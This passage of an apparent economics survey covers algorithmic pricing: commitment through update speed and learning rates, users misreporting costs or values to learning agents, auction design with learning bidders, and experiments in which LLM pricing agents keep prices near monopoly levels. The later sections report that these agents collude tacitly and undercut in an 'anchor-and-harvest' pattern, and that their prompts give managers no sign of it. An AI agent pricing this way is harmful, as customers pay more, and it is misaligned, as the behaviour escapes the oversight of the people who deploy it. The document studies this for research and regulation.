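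Salcedo's main result also concerns the limit in which firms almost never revise their algorithms. In their *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (2026), Lamba and Zhuk calculate that at an interest rate of 5% a year, even an effective discount factor of 0.5 would mean one revision every 20 years. Five revisions a year would give a factor of about 0.99. Their own result covers frequent revisions, but only if each firm considers only its rival's current algorithm when it chooses a new one. If firms may also consider past choices, patient firms can reach many other outcomes, including competitive prices. Lamba and Zhuk set these outcomes aside because they can require implausibly intricate plans. In one example, after one firm has installed a copier, the two firms take turns choosing "always low" for the next 13 revisions, and then one of them chooses "always high".

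A copying algorithm also lowers its price whenever its rival does, which is effectively a threat. Lamba and Zhuk's model therefore supports the claim that commitment raises prices, but not the stronger claim that prices can stay high without threats.

### Slow retailers and fast ones

Firms can also commit without meaning to. A shop that updates its prices once a week has in effect committed for a week against a rival that updates them every hour. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model this situation and find that simple algorithms can raise prices, make them differ between firms and worsen the price effects of mergers. They call the equilibrium competitive because the firms in their model do not punish each other for past behaviour.

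The logit market from the earlier sections shows how this can happen. If both firms set prices at the same time, each charges 1.473 and earns 0.223. Suppose instead that firm 1 is slower, so it sets its price first and firm 2 responds. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will respond to a higher price by raising its own, and its best price is about 1.64. Firm 2 undercuts it at about 1.55. Both firms earn more than before, 0.237 for firm 1 and 0.295 for firm 2, and customers pay more. Firm 1 has little reason to buy faster software, because if it caught up, both would return to earning 0.223. Since the goods differ, a constant high price is enough here, and firm 1 doesn't need to randomise.

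Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices from five large online retailers and found that each updated its prices at regular intervals. Some updated weekly, some daily and some within the hour, as they report in a letter to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The faster firms reacted to slower rivals' price changes and charged substantially less, as the model predicts. This pattern is not conclusive, since a discount retailer might charge less anyway and also invest more in pricing software. But it shows that a regulator could easily mistake the fast firm's low prices for a sign of healthy competition, when its speed may have raised everyone's prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law article that MacKay co-wrote, treats such price increases as a distinct kind of consumer harm that involves no collusion.

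### Firms that prefer slow learners

A firm can commit through the settings of its algorithm too. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) let two firms choose how fast their algorithms learn. There are two prices, and each algorithm gradually shifts from the high one to the low one, moving faster when the low price offers a larger gain. Prices always end at the competitive level, but the firms care about the profit they make on the way there.

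In the paper's example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Switching to the low price gains a firm 1 against a high-priced rival, but 2 against a low-priced one. As firm 1's price falls, firm 2 gains more from the low price, so its algorithm moves toward that price faster. Firm 1 then loses the profit it was making from firm 2's high price. If both algorithms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and firm 2's learning rate is 1, firm 1 does best with a learning rate of about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates, they settle at about 0.48.

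The opposite happens if undercutting a high-priced rival brings the larger gain. A faster firm then slows its rival down, and each firm wants to learn as fast as possible. Den Boer and colleagues' two-price market favors slow learning, because switching to the low price gains 0.03 against a high-priced rival and about 0.105 against a low-priced one. Slow learning also requires a firm to lose enough when its high-priced rival switches to the low price.

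Where an equilibrium with slow learning exists, the equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the rate at which firms discount future profit, so more patient firms choose slower algorithms. A regulator who checked only the prices these algorithms eventually reach would find nothing wrong with any of them.

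## The view that the people behind the agents are the real players

Most users enter what a unit costs them or what a click is worth to them in a dashboard and leave the rest to the agent. They don't write the algorithm or choose its learning rate. A false number makes the agent aim at the wrong target, but in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show that self-interested users can often do better by entering one, even when their agents learn well and serve nobody else.

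### The meta-game

In the model, each user has a true *type*, such as a unit cost, and makes a *declaration* to a fixed agent. The agents then play T rounds as if the declarations were true. User i's payoff is

Uᵢ = (1/T) × Σ uᵢ(sᵢ, aₜ)

where sᵢ is the user's true type and aₜ lists the actions that all the agents took in round t. The declarations do not appear in the formula, because they matter only through the actions they lead the agents to take. They are the moves in a game between the users, the *meta-game*. A meta-game is *manipulation-free* if it is a Nash equilibrium for every user to tell the truth.

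The agents are no-regret learners, which neither reward nor punish each other. An agent has low regret if no fixed action would have done much better against what the rivals' agents did. But if its user had declared something different to it, the rivals' agents would have acted differently.

The users' payoffs depend on where their agents end up, which low regret alone often doesn't determine. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a finite game, some no-regret algorithms converge to it. The algorithms in the proof follow a common schedule of actions and switch to an ordinary no-regret method if any of them departs from it. If a game has more than one such equilibrium, other no-regret algorithms alternate between two of them forever. The theory therefore focuses on games with a single coarse correlated equilibrium, where all no-regret agents reach the same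 long-run average.

### Firms that understate their costs

Take two firms in Cournot competition. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. The firms report costs x₁ and x₂ to their agents. With any no-regret algorithms, average output in this game settles at the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs, so firm 1's agent produces

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

and firm 2's agent produces the mirror image. If firm 1 reports a lower cost, its agent produces more. That pushes the price down, and firm 2's agent cuts its output in response.

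| Reported costs (firm 1, firm 2) | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36, 1/36 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32, 1/64 |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50, 1/50 |

When only firm 1 understates its cost, its margin shrinks from 1/6 to 1/8, but its sales rise by half and its profit by 12.5%. Firm 2, which reports its true cost, loses 44% of its profit. Firm 2 has the same reason to understate its own cost. Each firm's best report is (2 − the rival's report)/4, so the two reports are best replies to each other only when both equal 2/5.

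Each firm then earns 28% less than if both had been honest, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma between the users. Δ is about −2.2 on the profit-gain scale. Total output rises by a fifth, which raises buyers' surplus (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay) by 44%.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the same thing happens whenever both firms' costs are below half of the highest price any buyer would pay, or the two costs are close enough. When one firm's costs are much lower, it can drive its rival out of the market by reporting an even lower cost. If the true costs are 0.40 and 0.65 and both firms report honestly, the price is 0.683 and the lower-cost firm earns 0.080. If that firm reports 0.30 instead, its agent produces 0.35, which by itself lowers the price to 0.65. The rival can't make a profit at that price, so it stops selling, and the lower-cost firm earns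 0.0875.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium only in a few special cases. One is a market where production costs nothing, and that case depends on the model's rule that users cannot enter negative costs.

### Firms that overstate their costs

Firms that set prices for differentiated goods have the opposite incentive. Kolumbus and Nisan's method applies directly to the linear market from the section on faulty learning, though they do not work through this case. In that market, firm 1 sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ and production costs nothing. When the firms report honestly, no-regret agents settle at the competitive price of 0.667 and each firm earns 0.444.

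If firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs 0.09, the agent charges more, and firm 2's agent raises its price too. Firm 2's higher price sends customers back to firm 1, which more than makes up for the sales firm 1 loses by charging more. When both firms report strategically, each claims a cost of 1/11. Both prices rise to 0.727 and each firm earns 0.463, which gives a Δ of about 0.33.

Customers thus pay 9% more, even though neither agent punishes price cuts and both have learned to maximise profit at the costs they were given. This is a serious gap in the argument that good learning algorithms restore competition, because that argument assumes the algorithms maximise the firms' true profits.

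The two markets differ in how a rival's agent reacts. In Cournot competition, the rival's agent produces less when a user's agent becomes more aggressive, so users want aggressive agents and buyers benefit. In price competition, the rival's agent raises its price when the user's agent does, so users want restrained agents and buyers pay higher prices.

### Misreporting with a dominant strategy

Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which a user has a reason to lie even though her best action never depends on what her rival does. Rosa's agent chooses a row and Carl's agent chooses a column. Each cell shows Rosa's payoff and then Carl's, and k can be any number below 4.

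| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, k | 4, k − 1 |

Bottom always earns Rosa 1 more than Top, so it is her dominant strategy. If both users are honest, Rosa's agent learns to play Bottom, Carl's agent learns to reply with Left, and Rosa gets 2.

Now suppose Rosa tells her agent that the top-left cell is worth 5 to her instead of 1. In the reported game, neither agent can settle on a single action, and the only equilibrium is for both to mix. Carl's agent plays Left a quarter of the time, because only then do Rosa's two rows look equally good to her agent:

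5 × 1/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 3.5

Rosa's agent plays Top half of the time, which makes Carl's two columns equally good for him. Under Rosa's true payoffs, Top earns her 1 × 1/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 2.5 and Bottom earns her 3.5, so she averages 3. As she enters larger numbers, Carl's agent plays Left less often and her average payoff approaches 3.5.

Carl can then gain by misreporting too. If he reports his top-left payoff as just under 4 instead of 3, Right is hardly better than Left for his agent when Rosa's agent plays Top. His agent is now indifferent between Left and Right only if Rosa's agent plays Top almost always. The agents therefore spend nearly all their time in the top-right cell, where Rosa gets 3 and Carl gets 4. Both users are better off than if both had reported honestly.

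### The link to commitment

Rosa's lie works because it commits her agent to playing Top some of the time. If she could bind herself to Top before Carl chose, he would reply with Right, and she would get 3 instead of 2.

Kolumbus and Nisan generalise this to any two-player game in which one player has a dominant strategy. If that player's Stackelberg outcome differs from the Nash equilibrium under honest reports, the player gains by misreporting, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. In the proof, the player enters payoffs that make the Stackelberg action look dominant, so the player's agent learns to play it whatever the rival does. The rival reports honestly, so the rival's agent learns the best reply, and the first player receives the Stackelberg payoff.

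The result also covers games without a dominant strategy, as long as repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves a single outcome and some player would do better by committing first. The same logic applies in the Cournot example, where a firm that could commit first would produce 1/4, which is what firm 1's agent produces after a report of 3/8. A user can therefore get the advantage of committing first from a standard agent, without building a special algorithm.

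In two-action games where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, users may misreport in equilibrium, but each gets the same payoff as if everyone had told the truth. In matching pennies, one such game, telling the truth is an equilibrium.

### Second-price auctions

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid. The textbook advice for a second-price auction is to bid one's true value, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay. In a first-price auction, bidders should bid less than their value, since otherwise they gain nothing by winning.

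Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), finds that the usual bidding advice reverses when people report their values to learning agents that bid for them. Users should be honest in a first-price auction, but they can gain by exaggerating in a second-price auction.

Suppose two multiplicative-weights agents compete in a long series of second-price auctions on behalf of users who report values of 1 and 0.5. Neither agent may bid more than its user's reported value. The high-value agent soon learns to bid above 0.5. All such bids win at the same price, so their weights stay equal, and the agent eventually spreads its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1.

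The low-value agent now loses every auction. Every bid it could make earns zero, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding across the range from 0 to 0.5. Its higher bids are somewhat more likely because they won a few auctions at the start. In the simulations, the winner pays about 0.27 on average, below the textbook price of 0.5.

A user whose true value is 0.4 can take advantage of this. They always lose if they report 0.4 against a rival who reports 0.5, but if they report 1, their agent always wins and they gain about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the person who values it less. Exaggerating further helps, because the rival's agent wins fewer of the early auctions that could teach it to bid high. The losing user cannot win with any report below the winner's, so all such reports are equally good for them. The meta-game therefore has many equilibria, with very different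 revenues for the seller.

A long warm-up can remove the problem. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their result with earlier work by Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, in which all agents first bid at random for a long time. The low-value agent then collects enough evidence to settle on bidding its full value, and the winner pays the textbook price.

### First-price auctions

In first-price auctions, the agents' bids rise until they are close to the lower of the two reported values. Suppose that value is 0.50 and the lowest bid either agent still uses is 0.20. A bid of 0.20 wins only when the other agent also bids 0.20, and then only half of the time. A bid of 0.21 would win all of those auctions for 0.01 more. Mean-based agents therefore stop bidding 0.20, then 0.21, and so on up to about 0.50. The agent with the lower reported value will not go higher, and its rival can win by bidding 0.01 more.

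The winner thus pays roughly the loser's reported value, whatever the winner reported. Users face the rules of a second-price auction, even though their agents bid in a first-price one. A user with a value of 0.4 could beat a rival who reports 0.5 only by reporting more than 0.5, and would then pay 0.5. Reporting their true value is a dominant strategy for users, apart from small losses due to the size of the bid steps and the time the agents take to learn.

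The proof covers two mean-based agents and assumes that the pattern of their bids converges. Kolumbus and Nisan suspect from their simulations that multiplicative weights does not need this assumption. Low regret alone would not guarantee the result. If both users value the item at 1, the agents could divide their time equally between joint bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Neither would have any regret, yet the seller would receive only 0.46 on average. Mean-based agents leave this pattern because the smallest positive bid does better than a bid of 0 and costs almost nothing.

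*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) applies the same kind of equilibrium to first-price auctions with a minimum bid and agents that pursue different goals.

### Two advertising slots

When a first-price auction sells more than one slot, advertisers no longer do best by telling their bidding algorithms their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan studied two advertisers who both value a click at 1 and compete for two slots. The higher bidder gets the top slot, the lower slot gets half as many clicks, and each advertiser pays their own bid per click.

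If both users are honest, the agents outbid each other in small steps until their bids reach about 0.5. One agent then does better by dropping its bid to zero and taking the lower slot cheaply, and the bids start rising again. Each user earns about 0.52, slightly more than the 0.50 in the Nash equilibrium.

In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user reports the highest value the agent will accept and the other reports about 0.54. They earn about 0.83 and 0.50, together 89% of the two slots' total value. The seller gets the other 11%, down from 31% when both users report honestly. Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both exaggerate, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that fits the simulations closely, though nobody has proved that the agents must behave this way.

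### Q-learning bidders

Other algorithms can reverse the ranking of the two auction formats. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning bidders without memory, each with a value of 1 and a choice of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They ran 1,000 series of a million auctions. Average revenue per auction was 0.95, the competitive level, in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format.

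Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. They split the wins and earn 0.35 each on average. If one tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65, while the other earns nothing and starts trying other bids. Once both are at 0.35, each earns only 0.325. Their tables still hold a higher value for 0.30, which neither has updated since, so they eventually return to it. In a second-price auction, the agent that raises its bid has no reason to stop one step above its rival, because a bid of 0.80 wins at the same price as a bid of 0.35. The agents therefore tend to meet again at a much higher bid, and this repeats until they reach the highest bid.

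Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether Q-learners find the competitive bid more easily when it is a dominant strategy, as it is in the second-price auction. They ran auctions in which the winner pays a blend of the two bids. None of these auctions has a dominant strategy, yet competitive outcomes gradually became more common as the losing bid gained weight in the blend. Letting the agents experiment only with neighbouring bids made little difference. When the agents started at a low bid of 0.40 and explored enough, they returned to competitive bids in the second-price auction but not in the first-price one.

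A simple rule change raised first-price bids to near the competitive level in the simulations. The seller revealed the lowest bid that would have won, which let the agents update the value of every bid after each auction, like the synchronous sellers described earlier. The outdated high value for 0.30 then disappeared. Google began publishing this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory might instead use such information to coordinate.

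The two research teams therefore agree that first-price auctions become competitive with full information. Their second-price results differ at least partly because Kolumbus and Nisan's users have unequal values. The low-value agent cannot profit from any bid, so it stops learning. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders have equal values, so the losing bidder can always gain by bidding more.

The low first-price bids also depend on the starting values in the agents' tables, as *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found when it repeated the experiment. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, updated 2026) compared several types of algorithm. The format hardly mattered for Q-learners with constant values. Second-price auctions raised more money with *contextual bandits*, which also use information about each auction, while first-price auctions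 raised more with agents that manage a budget. Without budgets, the number of bidders mattered more than the format or any setting of the algorithms. An auctioneer who chose a format based on Q-learning experiments could therefore easily choose the wrong one for real advertisers, most of whom have budgets.

### Agents with budgets

Some autobidders multiply all of an advertiser's values by a common factor. They typically adjust that factor over time to keep the advertiser within a budget or to get a minimum return on spending, a method called *pacing*. An agent's regret is then the gap between what it achieved and what it could have achieved by buying the best set of slots within the same limit, given the rivals' bids.

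*Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) shows that no efficient method can guarantee low regret to all such advertisers at once in repeated second-price auctions. The result depends on the same kind of assumption that rules out a fast method for finding Nash equilibria.

The proof has two steps. First, an agent whose factor keeps rising and falling has regret, because it buys expensive slots at some times and misses cheaper ones at others. Second, low regret for everyone would therefore require steady factors, and steady factors would give a *pacing equilibrium*, in which each agent's factor is the best reply to the others. Finding such an equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In the markets the theorem covers, either some advertiser's regret or the amount by which they exceed their limit must grow in proportion to the number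 of auctions.

A platform that coordinates all the agents cannot avoid this either. The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show how common the problem is, but the problem can arise in very small markets. In simulations with three bidders, Yang and colleagues found that the factors cycled under two families of widely used algorithms and that every bidder's regret kept growing. They suggest that platforms watch for swings in the factors as a warning sign.

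Platforms can still make some promises about the market as a whole. According to Yang and colleagues, Gaitonde and colleagues proved that if every agent uses a common form of pacing, the allocation of slots achieves at least half of the best possible *liquid welfare*, a measure of value that takes budgets into account. Feng and colleagues found a similar bound for a meta-game in which advertisers choose their agents' budgets strategically. But an individual advertiser can do badly in a market that meets such a bound.

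### What the theory assumes about agents and users

Kolumbus and Nisan assume that each user has a fixed agent, although they expect other companies to offer a better one if a platform's agent serves its advertisers badly. In *AI Mediators* (2025), each stakeholder instead chooses an agent, and everyone's payoff depends on all the choices. The agents can differ in their language model, prompt or tools. Users who could choose their agent would not need to lie to it. In the Cournot example, firm 1 could install an agent that always produces 1/4.

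The agents in the theory also do not anticipate how their rivals will react, which seems realistic for advertising today. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) notes that the prevailing bidding algorithms treat all other bids as fixed. It proposes replacing them with a system that accounts for the agents' effects on each other and the platform's own goals. A false report could have quite different effects in such a system.

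The auctioneer may be a strategic player too. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) considers an auctioneer who can change the auction format from round to round, and looks for no-regret bidding algorithms that limit how much revenue the auctioneer can extract this way.

In the theory, users' payoffs are long-run averages, which is less of a problem for advertising than for shops. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, the gains from exaggeration appeared within 50,000 auctions, or ten days at 5,000 auctions a day. But convergence can be much slower, especially in first-price auctions between users with equal values. Real advertisers can also change their reports or restart a campaign at any time, whereas users in the model report only once.

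The most demanding assumption is that users understand how both agents will respond. In the Cournot market, a firm whose cost is below 1/2 can tell that it should understate its cost without knowing its rival's report, but it needs that report to work out by how much. Mistakes are more costly in a second-price auction. A user with a value of 0.4 who reports 1 makes a profit if the rival reports 0.5. If the rival reports 0.9, the user still wins, but pays at least 0.45 on average and loses money on the campaign.

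Kolumbus and Nisan model the agents as no-regret learners, and they cite studies of large advertising datasets in which bids are consistent with that model. They use proofs and simulations to argue that users will manipulate these agents, but they give no data on what real advertisers report to their agents.

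## Do language models price above the competitive level, and does it last when rivals differ?

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices, and den Boer and colleagues argue that the profits then come too late to matter. That objection does not apply to sellers that run on large language models, which can set reasonable prices from the first day because they have been trained on text that includes textbooks on competition between firms. If language models also price above the competitive level, slow learning cannot be the only cause, although they might still be making other mistakes.

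### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the first test in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds in the logit market from the earlier sections, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Before each round, each agent received its unit cost, the notes it had written for itself in the previous round, and up to 100 rounds of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The agents could not communicate, and they were not told the demand formula or that their rival was a computer program.

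The experiment compared two prompts. Both instruct the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The *profit prompt* adds that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The *undercutting prompt* instead allows risky or aggressive experiments and states that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

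In 21 runs with each prompt, prices generally ended above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to much higher prices than the undercutting prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to a monopolist's. The undercutting prompt's reminder that a lower price usually sells more gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit prompt consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether this was true. A manager or regulator who read either prompt would find no mention of cooperating with rivals, even though the choice of prompt affected what customers paid.

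The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again raised prices and profits, but only 76% of runs with that prompt ended above the competitive price, and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. But Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that their results also hold for GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high, so the high prices are not limited to older models.

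### Notes about price wars

The agents may keep prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these 221 sentences come from agents with the profit prompt. But fewer than 0.3% of all the sentences mention price wars, and agents that charge high prices might simply write more about keeping them high.

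To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset each run to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a planted sentence, and let the run continue. When the sentence advised avoiding drastic price cuts that could start a price war, the agent charged substantially more than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting, by contrast, lowered prices.

This is good evidence that the notes influence the price, whether or not they fully explain how the model sets it. It does not show that a price cut would have started a price war. Agents tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, with effects that faded over several rounds, and agents with the profit prompt reacted more strongly. This pattern is consistent with a price war, but a seller that simply follows its rival's price, with no intention of punishing it, would produce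 a similar one.

### What the seller sees

A prompt is only one part of how a firm sets up a language model. Bichler and colleagues, whose round robin of standard learners mostly ended at competitive prices, used the same market to compare two ways of deploying Gemini 3 Flash. In that market, 1,000 customers buy from the cheapest seller, each unit costs the seller 0.10, and no customer will pay more than 0.36.

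The *raw-history agent* works much like the agents of Fish and colleagues. It sets one price every round after reading the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices. The *summary agent* reads only a summary of the sales and earnings from its own prices. It assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and the software uses these probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. A firm might choose the summary agent because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

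When two raw-history agents competed, customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. Two summary agents quickly cut their prices to the lowest on the list, and customers kept 95% of the gains, at an average price of about 0.11. The prompt does not explain the difference, because the summary agents that updated every 50 rounds used the profit prompt and still became competitive.

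Bichler and colleagues changed features one at a time in the logit market to find out which mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the actual price and the competitive one. With all the changes together, prices were 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Each version had five runs, and the results varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

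A simple rule can imitate the summary agent well. It gives each price a score:

score = recent profit − β × steps above the most-used price

where β is a fixed penalty. The rule shifts probability towards prices with high scores but keeps much of its previous mix. Suppose two such sellers mostly charge 0.23, so each earns 65. If one happens to draw 0.217, the next price down, it serves everyone and earns 117, and that price gains weight. A seller that tries 0.243 sells nothing, and the penalty makes it slow to try a higher price again. Both sellers drift downwards. On runs that Bichler and colleagues had not used to fit the rule, its final prices differed from the summary agent's by only 0.02 on average.

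### One seller holds the price up and the other undercuts it

Real competitors will probably deploy their agents in different ways. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that updated every round. When each could see the other's price, the raw-history agent charged the maximum of 0.36 throughout the last 100 rounds. The summary agent charged the same price in two thirds of those rounds and one step less, 0.347, in the rest.

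When both charge 0.36, each earns 130. When the summary agent charges 0.347, it earns 247 and its rival earns nothing. On average, the summary agent earns about 169 a round and the raw-history agent about 87. The raw-history agent, which holds the price up, gets only a third of the profit, but still far more than the 13 or less it would earn at competitive prices. Together the two earn 98% of what a monopolist would.

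Bichler and colleagues call this pattern *anchor-and-harvest*. One agent keeps its price high, or repeatedly returns to a high price, and another undercuts it to take the customers.

Hiding the raw-history agent's price from the summary agent did not restore competition. The summary agent's own sales still showed that high prices were profitable, so it raised its price after its rival did. Prices then cycled around an average of 0.26, and the summary agent took 71% of the profit. Limits on information that lower prices when both sellers face them may therefore do much less when one seller keeps its price high and the effect shows in the other's sales.

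Each of these mixed markets was run only once, so the figures are examples rather than averages. Other combinations ended differently. In three-seller markets that combined the two types of agent, prices fell to about 0.115, close to cost. Four raw-history agents all charged the maximum from round 74 onwards.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also kept prices high. Without reasoning, two differently deployed agents charged the maximum in almost every round and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the average price fell only to 0.34, but one agent took 96% of the profit.

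### Rivals that run other software

Many language-model sellers will compete against ordinary repricing rules. One rule in Bichler and colleagues' experiments raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round, the raw-history agent matched the rule's price exactly. Both sellers make sales when their prices are equal, so the rule kept raising its price, and both had reached the maximum by round 21.

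Against learning algorithms, the advantage depended on how much information the rival had. The summary agent undercut Exp3, UCB, PPO and the bandit version of Blum and Mansour's method while they were still experimenting, which earned it 71% to 72% of total profit over 2,000 rounds. A firm could therefore have good reason to buy a language-model agent that never raises prices.

A learner with full information was harder to beat. In one run, an algorithm called coin betting stayed a step or two below the raw-history agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the raw-history agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

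Q-learning rivals also brought prices down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners until they settled, then matched one of them with a language-model seller in the logit market. After 1,000 rounds, the lower of the two prices averaged 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8% if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues think prices fell because Q-learners cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation.

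A simpler explanation for the lower prices is that a trained Q-learner at first does badly against an unfamiliar rival, even another Q-learner, as Calvano and colleagues found when they tested theirs with new partners. The experiment by Keppo and colleagues therefore shows that this pairing lowers prices, but not that a mixture of algorithms would do so in general.

### Four models in one market

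Competing firms may also buy agents built on models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers in the logit market, using a shortened version of the profit prompt. The sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, the cheapest models their makers offered. Lee set reasoning to the lowest level each model allowed.

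With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows the average price and profit gain (Δ) over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Δ | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
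| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Claude and Gemini sellers captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. GPT sellers captured none because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level. Customers were worse off than they would have been with a cartel, and so many stopped buying that profits fell below those of ordinary competition.

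Even in the profitable markets, the agents showed little of the punishment that Calvano and colleagues describe. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices usually fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly held steady. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%.

In four Gemini runs, prices settled at the sellers' opening price of 3.00, although each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit there. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. Sellers in most Claude and Gemini markets did not make this cut. Nobody has tested how rivals would react to such a large and lasting cut, but the low rate of retaliation suggests that inertia explains much of these high prices.

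Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Δ averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's high opening price tended to raise the other sellers' prices. Two DeepSeek sellers earned far more alongside two Gemini sellers than in an all-DeepSeek market. Claude's lower opening price had no such effect, and sellers in markets that combined Claude with DeepSeek or GPT earned less than the average for the corresponding same-model markets.

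Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less profitable than the average same-model market. The other differences were not statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT sellers were a more obvious source of instability. Markets with them settled in 11 of 100 runs, compared with 102 of 120 for markets without them.

When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers competed, Gemini raised prices but got little of the gain. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller earns about 0.167 a round and each DeepSeek seller about 0.197. A Gemini seller could raise its profit to 0.187 by matching DeepSeek's price, at least until the others reacted, but Gemini sellers rarely did this.

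In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. (With one seller of each model, Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek.) Lee compares this pattern to the economic theory of price leadership, in which the leader loses sales to followers that charge a little less. The pattern also closely resembles anchor-and-harvest, which Bichler and colleagues found with one model in two deployments. Both patterns imply that a firm can profit from high prices that its own agent did nothing to start.

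### Differences in patience and information

Rivals can differ even if they use the same model. One firm may want quick sales while another plans for years, and one may buy better data about its competitors. Keppo and colleagues started from a simple theory of how such differences affect collusion. Each seller charges either a high or a low price, and a cut that the rival detects leads to low prices forever. A seller keeps to the high price if its discount factor δ is at least

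(gain from one cut) / (gain from one cut + ρ × loss per round from a price war)

where ρ is the probability that the rival detects the cut.

In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, a seller that cuts its price gains 0.030 once, but loses 0.115 in each round of a price war. If its rival always notices the cut, collusion can last only if the seller values next round's profit at least about 0.21 times as much as this round's. This threshold rises to 0.35 if the rival notices half of the time, and to 0.73 if it notices one time in ten. Both sellers have to meet their thresholds, so one impatient or badly informed seller can be enough to prevent collusion.

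The experiments used a small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in the logit market with all prices available. The prompt stated the discount factor, and each version had ten runs.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
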